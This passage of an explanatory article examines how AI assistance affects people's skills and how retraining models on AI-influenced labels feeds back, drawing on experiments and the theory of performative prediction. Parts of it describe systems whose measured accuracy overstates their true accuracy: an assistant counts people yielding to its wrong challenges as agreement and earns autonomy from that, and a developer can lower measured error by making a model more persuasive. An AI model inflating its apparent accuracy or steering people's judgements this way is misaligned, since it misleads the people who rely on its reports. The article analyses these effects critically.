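Testing for upskilling inhibition, where beginners never acquire the skill, requires a different experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

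Programmers who had used the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), and they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, gives the average scores as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The biggest difference was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one) and had to fix them alone. Programmers also need debugging skills to judge AI-written code, so someone who learned a library with the chatbot might later approve faulty suggestions even though they hadn't lost any skill.

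Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the chatbot. Those who had it write or debug their code averaged between 24% and 39%, while those who asked for explanations averaged between 65% and 86%. But the groups had only two to seven members each, and Shen and Tamkin sorted people into them after watching what they did, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

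In the pilot studies, 35% of the people on the first recruitment platform who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers switched to another platform and checked screen recordings. A developer who asks remote workers for unassisted labels could easily have the same problem.

### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse without AI because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. Of these, 644 solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and they were given three more problems to do alone. The other participants worked without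 AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.24). In the reading experiment, both differences were significant.

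Deskilling is a poor description of this result, because ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made adults forget how to add fractions. In each experiment, the extra skipping could account for at most about half of the gap in correct answers. Some of the rest may come from missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through similar problems and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

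Even a brief effect could matter to someone collecting labels. An annotator who switches from assisted items to a batch of unassisted ones is in much the same position as these participants. An annotator who wants to give up on an item but can't skip it would probably make a quick guess, which looks like any other label in the data.

### Hints instead of answers

In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Since participants chose how to use the AI, these results don't show that hints are harmless.

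In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two designs of an AI assistant in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. According to Knowledge at Wharton, some students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface (GPT Base), others used a version that drew on input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers (GPT Tutor), and a third group had neither.

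During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this drop. Like the programmers, the students were still learning, so those with GPT Base had mostly failed to build a skill rather than lost one.

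An assistant that only gave hints might help annotators in the same way, and they would have no finished answer to copy. But good hints are easier to write for school exercises, where a teacher already knows the answer, than for new items that a developer pays people to label.

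## Performative prediction: the mathematics of a model that changes its own data

In the studies of pilots, endoscopists and programmers, nobody retrained the AI on what people did with it. Theorists have worked out what would happen if a developer repeatedly retrained a model this way. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework that most of this work uses.

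In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast matches the outcome it brings about.

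### The distribution map

Developers normally assume that their data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map, D(θ). The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data the developer will collect after deploying the model with those parameters. In an annotation project, D(θ) would describe the items together with the labels people give them while looking at the model's suggestions.

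A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ appears in both places, a developer can lower this risk by fitting the data better or by shifting the data toward something easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

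A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this one produces, so a developer who retrains it gets the same model back. The developer can easily check stability by retraining once. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that checking optimality would require knowing how every other model would do on the data that it would itself produce.

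A coin whose odds depend on the forecast shows the difference, in an example simplified from the 2020 paper with numbers added. If a forecaster announces a probability *q* of heads, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2*q*. The stable forecast is 0.75, since 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower error, 0.1833, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

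### When retraining settles down

In the basic version of retraining, the developer deploys a model θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and chooses θₜ₊₁ to minimise the average loss on those data. Whether this converges depends on three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance Δ apart, their data distributions are at most εΔ apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.
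- β, the smoothness, limits how strongly the data affect training. If a data point moves by a distance *d*, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β*d*. The original theorem puts the same limit on how fast the slope changes with the parameters.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A loss with a large γ is a steep-sided bowl with one clear lowest point.

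Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point and retraining approaches it from any starting model. After *k* rounds, the model's distance from the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^*k* times the initial distance.

The proof compares two models before and after the developer retrains each once. If the models start a distance Δ apart, their data are at most εΔ apart, so the slopes of their training losses differ by at most βεΔ. Because each loss has curvature of at least γ, the minima, which are the retrained models, are at most βεΔ/γ apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, the retrained models are therefore closer together than the originals, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

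Without these conditions, retraining can fail to ever reach a stable point. Suppose a navigation app predicts a clear road, which attracts so many drivers that the road jams. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, so drivers stay away, and the next version predicts a clear road again. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point by any method can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which researchers doubt that an efficient algorithm exists.

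Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small compared with γ and the loss doesn't change too fast with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so retraining converges, but to the model with the highest performative risk of any model.

### The truth is 100 and the model predicts 80

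Suppose the correct answer to a labeling question is 100. People working alone answer 98 on average, and the first model predicts 80. People who see the prediction give their own answer 20% of the weight and the model's 80%, so their labels average 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 80 = 83.6.

A developer who compares the model with these labels finds a gap of 3.6 points, but the model is 18 points from what people would have said alone and 20 from the truth. Squared error, the usual loss for numerical predictions, makes the understatement worse. The gap contributes about 13 to the error, when it would contribute 324 if people had labeled alone.

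Retraining on the average label moves the model's prediction to 83.6. The next labels average 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 83.6 = 86.48, which becomes the next model's prediction. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the prediction approaches 98. In the theorem's terms, ε is 0.8 because moving the prediction by one point moves the labels by 0.8 points. For squared error, β equals γ, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1.

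The weight that people put on the model determines how fast this happens:

| Weight on the model | First average label | Gap the developer sees | Retrainings to get within 1 point of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 83.6 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 80.9 | 0.9 | 57 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | Never |

At a weight of 0.8, a developer who retrains every three months would need more than three years. At a weight of 1, which is full deference, the labels match the model perfectly, so the model stays at its starting value, whether that is 80 or any other number.

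The averages would be the same if people copied the model's answer 80% of the time and otherwise ignored it. But if the developer then used the most common answer as the label, the label would always be the model's own answer, 80, and the model would never improve, even though a fifth of the answers were independent.

Now suppose that people's skill declines until they would say 90 on their own. A model that starts at 80 settles at 90. A model that had already reached 98 falls to 90 too. Its first new labels average 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 98 = 96.4, and each retraining takes it further from the truth. At first, the developer would see a gap of only 1.6 points between the model and the labels, and would probably treat it as a small error to correct.

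Anchoring therefore slows the model's correction and makes the model look more accurate than it is, but unlike deskilling, it does not change where the model ends up. The example assumes the two effects are separate, though a long period of anchoring also gives people more time to lose their skill.

*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models how an algorithm that influences house prices can also seem more accurate than it is. Sellers rely partly on the algorithm's estimate when they set a price, and the algorithm later trains on those sales. Its measured error understates its true error, which is higher than if it had learned from sales it had not influenced. Sellers who understand this rely on the estimates less, which weakens the feedback loop but doesn't stop it.

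### When the label is only a proxy

In the framework's standard examples, the recorded outcome is what the developer wants to predict. With AI-assisted labels, the model changes the labels but not the truth they are meant to record. Performative risk is defined to measure the model's error against the labels, not against that truth.

In the example, the performative risk is (0.2)² × (98 − θ)², plus any random variation in the labels. It is lowest at θ = 98, so the stable model is also the optimal one, and it is 2 points off. Under full deference the first term disappears, and every model is both stable and optimal, including one that predicts 80 or 8. A developer trying to minimise performative risk could do so by making the model more persuasive, which would be steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense.

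They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces give the developer no reason to doubt it. Similarly, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that one can always make predictions that are accurate about the outcomes they influence, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

A theory of assisted labels must treat the truth as a separate, fixed quantity if it is to cover accuracy in the ordinary sense. It must also describe how the quality of people's answers depends on the quality of the model. Sühr and colleagues call this relationship the collaborative characteristic function, and laboratory experiments can measure it.

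### How much retraining can recover

The recursion in the 80-and-98 example is a special case of the one in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). Hardt assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and a term proportional to the model's prediction. With suitable adjustments, retraining finds the direction of the stable signal even when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal. For example, if clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on their quality, repeated retraining can still lead the platform to rank by quality.

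Hardt also shows that a developer doesn't have to wait for convergence. In the example, two retrainings are enough to calculate the end point. The first three models predict 80, 83.6 and 86.48, so the prediction rises by 3.6 and then by 2.88. The ratio 2.88 / 3.6 gives the weight on the model, 0.8. The part of the labels that comes from people is then 83.6 − 0.8 × 80 = 19.6. People's unaided view has the remaining weight of 0.2, so that view, which is also the end point, is 19.6 / 0.2 = 98.

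But the calculation needs both the weight and people's unaided judgement to stay constant. If unaided judgement slips from 98 to 97 before the second retraining, the third model predicts 86.28 instead of 86.48, and the same formula gives about 94, which is three points too low. Hardt notes that such drift breaks the method. As long as the model's influence stays safely below full strength, the effect of the first model still fades, and later models follow people's unaided judgement as it changes. If people are losing their skill, the models will get worse too.

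*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies such drift in a credit-scoring simulation where some applicants respond to the model and others don't. When the applicants who don't respond changed randomly from round to round, retraining stayed closer to stability if their share shrank quickly, but when they stayed the same, a larger share of them helped stability. Labels given without AI assistance could likewise stabilize or destabilize retraining, depending on whether the people who give them are changing.

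If the model's influence is so strong that retraining would diverge, Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions during training. This shrinks the predictions, so only their relative order is meaningful. That order can also be wrong if people defer to the model more on some items than on others. Suppose people would rate two items 98 without the model, but give its prediction a weight of 0.8 on the first and 0.95 on the second. With a penalty of 0.2 in Hardt's formula, the predictions settle at 49 for the first item and 19.6 for the second. Annotators who defer to the model mainly on difficult items would therefore lower those items in the ranking.

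The same mathematics covers language models that train on a mixture of human text and their own output. If half of each new training set is fresh human text and the developer discards the old data, the model's distance from human text halves every round. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds equal amounts of human and model text each round, the distance shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes roughly a hundred times as many rounds. Both results assume that the model did not influence the human text, so text that people wrote with a chatbot would count partly as model output.

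### Missing labels and samples that react

All these results assume that the developer gets a label for every case, or at least for a representative sample. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when the model also determines which cases get labels. For example, a bank that uses a model to approve loans sees repayments only on the loans it grants.

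The simplest example has a single parameter, which can range from 0 to some maximum. With labels for everyone, the best value is 0. But any model above 0 accepts only one of the two kinds of applicant, and retraining on the accepted ones moves the parameter to its maximum. The developer ends up as far as possible from the best value even though the population doesn't react to the model, and more data of the same kind would not help.

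Valdrighi and colleagues propose estimating a range for the missing labels and training against the worst case within it. This keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable point, and the bound tightens as the range narrows or as more cases get labels. In their lending simulations, the method did almost as well as retraining with every label. But the method needs some outside knowledge about the rejected cases to narrow the range, which otherwise covers every possibility.

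A developer may also train a model on one group and deploy it to a larger one. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well results from the first group carry over to the second when people in either group react to the predictions. In the worst case, people in the training group behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. Similarly, a tool could look much better with an annotation team that has learned to follow it than with new staff who distrust it.

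They illustrate their bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (about 3%) had at least one change in their recorded data after two weeks. They treat these changes as responses to a model's predictions, and their bound then guarantees with 95% confidence that the population error exceeds the sample error by at most 0.3 units of logarithmic loss. This guarantee is loose, since a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of only 0.69. About 0.29 of the 0.3 comes from the 3% whose data changed, and only 0.01 from the limited sample size.

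Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the more a model changes its data, the less a developer can reliably learn from them. The first model, which the developer trained before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee. That guarantee is a worst-case bound, so the first model may not perform best. The later data are still useful for estimating how strongly people respond.

### What fails for large neural networks

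The convergence theorem requires a loss that is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, with a single minimum. Neural networks don't have such a loss, because many different parameter settings can give equally good predictions and training may end at any of them. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by measuring the distance between models by their predictions. Squared error is bowl-shaped in the predictions even when it isn't in the parameters. This approach also describes annotators more naturally, because people react to a model's outputs.

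In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data can change. Anything that can occur in the data under one model must be possible under every other. This assumption is reasonable for yes-or-no labels but questionable for free text, where an annotator may copy an invented reference that nobody would have written without assistance. Networks with a fixed architecture also can't represent every blend of their predictions, so retraining is only guaranteed to get close to a stable model.

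The assumption that data respond gradually to changes in a model is also doubtful. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help, so the outcome jumps. A moderation tool that shows a "probably spam" tag above a certain score would make labels jump in the same way. Their second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), calls the limits usually assumed on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

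Farina and Perdomo avoid those limits by letting the developer choose at random among several models for each prediction. Some mixture of models is always stable on average, however people respond. Their newer algorithm finds one in a number of deployments roughly proportional to the parameter count, which is too many for a network with billions of parameters. It also still requires a convex loss. Stability has the same limitation as before, because any mixture is stable if annotators copy everything.

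Even when the loss is well behaved, the original theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect minimiser. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample version requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features in each data point. For text or images, that number would far exceed the size of any real dataset.

Perdomo and colleagues also require that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This requirement fails wherever deskilling occurs, whatever kind of model the developer uses, because an annotator who has used an assistant for a year may respond to it differently from one who started yesterday. Farina and Perdomo extend the stability result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. But their result concerns how well the models fit the resulting labels, and people who have lost their skill can produce labels that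 are very easy to fit.

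## Laboratory experiments that reproduce parts of the loop

In laboratory experiments, researchers can pick tasks with known answers, so they can measure how the quality of people's answers depends on the quality of the model. Two studies that did this, each with about 1,400 participants, seem to conflict. In one, people improved on poor suggestions so much that a model trained on their answers should get better. In the other, people picked up a model's bias, which showed even when they answered a question before seeing the model's answer.

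### Above or below the 45-degree line

In the theory of Sühr and colleagues, a firm retrains its model on people's assisted answers without knowing how good the answers are, like the healthcare company described earlier. The theory represents the real quality of an answer as its utility, which the firm never sees. Utility is highest for the correct answer and falls as answers get further from it.

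The collaborative characteristic function gives the average utility of people's answers for each level of model utility. If the model's answers have utility *u*, people's answers have utility

Δ(*u*) = *u* + δ,

where δ is the amount that people add, or take away if it is negative.

The curve plots the quality of people's answers on the vertical axis against the model's quality on the horizontal axis. The two are equal along the 45-degree line. Where the curve is above this line, people improve on the model, so a new model that reproduces their answers is better than the old one. Where it is below the line, people make the answers worse, and the next model is worse too. The firm reaches a stable point where the curve meets the line.

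A curve can meet the line more than once. Suppose it rises steadily and meets the line at 60, 75 and 90, staying below it from 60 to 75 and above it from 75 to 90. If a firm launches a model of quality 76, quality then rises toward 90, but starting at 74 would make it fall toward 60.

If the curve never drops below the line, quality can only rise or stay the same, and if it never goes above the line, quality can only fall or stay the same. Sühr and colleagues prove that the firm reaches a stable point in both cases. Utility has a maximum and a minimum, and changes below a certain size don't count in the theory, so the number of steps is limited.

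The theory assumes that each new model reproduces people's answers perfectly. If training loses some quality, the next version will be better only if people improve on the current model by more than that loss. The curve can also differ between two models of equal quality, since people may find one model's mistakes easier to spot.

### Filling a knapsack with a model's help

Sühr and colleagues measured part of such a curve by asking people to fill a knapsack. Participants chose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack as much value as possible without going over a weight limit. A computer can find the best selection, but people working alone found it only about a fifth of the time. The main score was the value of a person's selection as a percentage of the best possible value. Packing items at random scores about 60%.

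The researchers recruited participants online in the UK and gave each of them ten problems, with three minutes per problem. 1,408 people finished, but the researchers excluded those who had reloaded the page or used the back button, which left 1,289 for the analysis. Some participants worked alone, while the others each saw suggestions from one of six models. The models' own selections averaged between 72% and 92% of the best value, depending on the model.

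People working alone scored 90.9%. With help from a model that scored 72% on its own, they scored 89.4%. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), although it was significant in a regression that adjusted for time spent on each problem. With the 92% model, people scored 92.6%, so a 20-point improvement in the model raised their scores by only about 3 points.

Bonuses made no measurable difference to scores. Some participants earned nothing extra for better answers, while others earned 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. Each group's average score was between 88.6% and 90%. But the researchers only varied the bonus for people working without a model, so the result doesn't show whether a bonus would make people check a model's suggestions more carefully. Most participants also said they were already putting in a lot of effort.

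### From a 72% model to a stable point near 92%

If each new model is exactly as good as the answers it learns from, these results imply the following path for a firm that starts with the 72% model. The second row is an estimate based on the results for models of similar quality.

| Version | Model's own answers | People's answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 89.4% |
| Second | 89.4% | about 92% |
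| Third | about 92% | about 92.6% |

At 92%, people improved on the model by only half a percentage point, well within chance (p = 0.46), so Sühr and colleagues treat this level as a stable point. The climb takes about two retrainings because people relied mostly on their own judgement. In the earlier example, where people gave the model's prediction a weight of 0.8, the climb took 13 retrainings.

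Where the stable point falls depends on the measure. When only perfect selections counted, people improved significantly on all six models, and the curve did not meet the line anywhere in the tested range.

No downward spiral appeared with any of the six models. People sometimes submitted a selection worth less than the one the model had suggested, even though the screen showed the value of both. The better the model, the more often people followed it, but when they didn't, their own selection was also more likely to be worse than the suggestion. If everyone had submitted the better of the two selections, the curve would have been higher and the stable point better. A firm could choose the better answer automatically for knapsacks, where anyone can add up the values, but not for diagnoses.

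These inferior answers suggest that a very good model could get worse through retraining. Nobody can improve on a perfect model, so overruling it with worse answers lowers the average. If the measured curve continued at the same gentle slope, people with a 97% model would submit answers worth about 93%, and a firm that retrained on them would lose most of its lead over the stable point. The experiment didn't test a model that good, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost accuracy in the same way by overruling a near-perfect AI.

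The researchers also did not run the loop itself, in which each model would be trained on the previous group's answers. That would have meant repeating the study round after round, so to save money they trained all six models on correct solutions. They later checked that models trained on participants' answers covered a similar range of quality. But a model that learns from people may make mistakes that look reasonable to people, and those would be harder to catch than the mistakes of a model that has not learned enough. Sühr and colleagues think the two kinds of model are unlikely to follow the same path. Each person solved only ten problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about complacency or deskilling.

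### Sad faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained a model on people's answers. In their first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, with each group shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias occurred mostly in the first quarter of the trials and then shrank without any AI.

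The researchers trained a neural network for image recognition on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups. Half of the groups were more sad, but the network answered "more sad" for 65% of the 300. The same network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the first network's bias came from the answers it was trained on.

The people's answers were only 63% accurate, and this noise explains how a bias of 3 percentage points became one of 15. Suppose people label a certain kind of ambiguous group "more sad" 55% of the time. A network that must give a single answer will make the fewest errors on those labels by always answering "more sad". Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels, both "more sad" 53% of the time. When the labels were otherwise correct, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. When they were otherwise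 random, it answered "more sad" every time. A network that reported probabilities could have reproduced the 55%, so the amplification comes partly from turning uncertain judgements into single answers.

Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. They first judged 150 groups alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. For each of the next 300, they answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network gave a different answer, they switched 33% of the time.

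Participants' first answers changed too. Over the 300 trials, they called 56.3% of the groups more sad before seeing the network's answer, and that share rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They had learned the network's bias and could not have been copying, because they had not yet seen its answer for that group.

This is harder for a developer to fix than deference, because even labels made without AI help would contain a bias that people had learned from other items. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute in which participants sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was gone, although the task was easy enough to do well alone. Warning people that an AI can be wrong reduced this effect, much as Skitka's warnings reduced the number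 of wrong instructions people followed.

### Human partners and an accurate AI

Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people to test whether any biased partner would have the same effect. A new group saw 100 of the original answers and then judged new faces alone. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, so they did not amplify the bias as the network had. The researchers then showed this group's answers to another group. In two more versions, they told participants that the AI was a person or that the person was an AI. Each version had 50 participants.

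| Actual partner | What participants were told | Change in "more sad" first answers | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | +6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Person | +3.9 points | 17% |
| Person | AI | +2.5 points | 32% |
| Person | Person | +0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Believing that the partner was an AI roughly doubled or tripled how often people switched. Whether the partner actually was an AI also made a difference, but the AI was more biased than the human partners (65% compared with about 55%), so an equally biased person might have had a similar effect. The experiment shows how a slight human bias can become strong enough for others to learn once a model has amplified it.

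In a second experiment, which included an accurate AI, 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and the researchers measured how these initial estimates changed. Each participant worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always right, one was too high by 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors about as large as the biased one's.

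With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased algorithm, their average estimate went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. Neither effect appeared with the algorithm that made random errors. In follow-up experiments where 50 people worked with only one algorithm for longer, the accurate one reduced their error by 3.6 points, and the biased one pushed their estimates 5 points too high. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal.

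The last experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers prompted it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of its pictures showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of line-ups before seeing such pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that simulated AI bias also amplified people's stereotypes about white men and women in several samples of adults.

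Glickman and Sharot write that small errors can snowball, but they followed the loop only from people to a network and on to other people. They did not train a second network on the answers of people who had used the first. Those answers were more biased than the original ones, so a second network would probably have learned from worse data. But people also corrected their own bias when they worked alone, and only further rounds could show which effect is stronger.

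### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Sühr and colleagues measured how good the answers were, while Glickman and Sharot mainly measured whether the errors leaned in one direction. A model can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. The face network was slightly more accurate than the people it learned from (66% compared with 63%), even though its bias was five times as large. People who worked with the biased dot algorithm shifted their estimates upward, but their average error did not increase significantly.

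A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss this. Like shared errors, errors in the same direction don't cancel out when several people label each item.

The tasks also differed in how easily people could catch a mistake. In the knapsack study, people had three minutes per problem and could see the value of the model's selection next to their own. The faces disappeared after half a second, so participants had little more than a brief impression to compare with the network's answer. Content moderation and chatbot rating probably fall in between, depending on how much checking an item needs and how much time people have.

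The models' errors also came from different sources. Sühr and colleagues trained theirs on correct solutions, while the face network learned from people's mistakes, as a deployed system would. When a firm retrains on its users' answers, the outcome may therefore be worse than the knapsack result suggests. The face result depends on an AI that was strongly biased and only slightly more accurate than its users. People's judgement improved when Glickman and Sharot gave them an accurate AI, much as answers in the knapsack study improved with better models.

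### Several rounds with real people

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) ran a full loop for six rounds in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. In their game, a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person describes three to five of them, and the model has to select exactly those. When it picks a wrong shape, the person usually objects or rephrases. After each round of about 330 games, a language model read the conversations and judged whether people had approved of each selection. The researchers then retrained the game-playing model on the selections that people seemed to approve of.

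The model succeeded in 31% of games at first and 82% by the end. The original model, brought back as a control, succeeded in 33%, so people had not simply become better at describing shapes.

The people in this game knew which shapes were the targets, so they had no reason to defer to the model and could recognise every wrong selection. Retraining on feedback worked well when people could see the mistakes, which supports the optimistic findings of the knapsack study. A radiologist or fact-checker who uses an AI because the answer is uncertain has a reason to defer to it and can't recognise every mistake.

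*Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (2024) comes closer to that position, but the researchers retrained each AI only once. Participants did a balancing task on a computer while arrows showed which way an AI suggested moving. The researchers fine-tuned each AI on cases where people had disagreed with it, then had people try the old and new versions in a second session. People used each version for only 90 seconds, which is too short for anyone to lose skill.

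Other researchers have followed several generations of people without updating the AI. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), an AI demonstrated a counterintuitive strategy to some of the first participants, and later participants learned from earlier ones. This design tests whether people keep what they learn from a machine. What they learn could be a good strategy or, as with the faces, a bias.

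None of these experiments retrained a model several times on the answers of people who had relied on it for things they did not know. Researchers could do this with the face task by training a second network on the final answers of people who had used the first, giving it to a new group, and continuing for five rounds. In a parallel chain, each new network would learn from people who had worked alone. With 50 people per round in each chain, the experiment would need 500 people. Chance events in the first round could affect every later round, so researchers would need to repeat the whole comparison. Running it three times would take 1,500 people, about as many as each of the two main studies recruited.

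### Simulated people

Simulations can easily run many rounds, but the programmer has to decide how the simulated people respond. In Adapala (2025), *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, a classifier of handwritten digits learned from artificial feedback that got worse as the classifier did. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 57% in ten rounds. When the program looked up known correct labels to fix errors, accuracy held steady at about 95%. This illustrates what would happen if people's feedback got worse along with the model, but the simulation assumes this decline instead of testing for it.

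Adapala also trained a small language model repeatedly on its own summaries of scientific papers. Adapala reports that filtering out poor summaries improved the model by 6.6%, but that gain is measured from a dip after the first round. The main score, which measures overlap with a reference text, started and ended the five rounds at 0.1746. Without the filter it fell to 0.1684, so the filter prevented a small loss rather than producing a gain, although two other automatic scores rose slightly. The filter also used the overlap score, so it required reference summaries, which a firm that relies on its users' judgement would not have.

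A more realistic design shows how a system can count people's deference as accuracy. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes an assistant for customer-support decisions. The assistant stores each final decision and looks up similar cases later, without retraining its language model. At first it only observes. Once its answers agree with the human's often enough, it starts to challenge decisions that differ from its own, and if agreement rises further, it can decide cases alone.

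The assistant measures how often it agrees with the person's final decision, made after any challenge. If someone gives in to a wrong challenge, the assistant counts this as a success and stores the wrong answer as a precedent. Suppose the assistant is right in 80% of cases and the person's first answer is always right, but the person gives in to 60% of the wrong challenges. Agreement then rises from 80% to 92% as soon as the challenges begin, although the assistant has not improved, and 12% of the newly stored decisions are wrong. Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge that agreement is a reason to grant autonomy only if people's final decisions are reliable enough. Their simulated users followed preset rules for accepting challenges, so it has yet to be tested how often real staff would give in.

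The assistant could avoid this error by comparing its answer with the person's first decision, which it already collects. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related remedy for models that receive their own claims back from people. Simulated people relayed a model's reports for three rounds, and could do so more often when the model was more confident. Models trained to distinguish relayed reports from new evidence made errors that were 65% to 91% smaller on average, depending on the model and the measure. However, these models were given the source of each report. A developer applying this method to assisted labels would need a record of what each person had seen before answering.

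## Hospital warning systems retrained after deployment

A hospital warning system monitors patients' vital signs and test results and alerts staff when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. Patients, treatments and record-keeping change over the years, so the developer eventually has to retrain the model. By then, many of the records describe patients whose doctors had seen its alerts. Most research on how this affects retraining uses simulations built on real patient records, but one Toronto hospital has tried to measure the effect on its own wards.

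### One patient, two misleading records

Imagine a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia. The model predicts that she will die within days.

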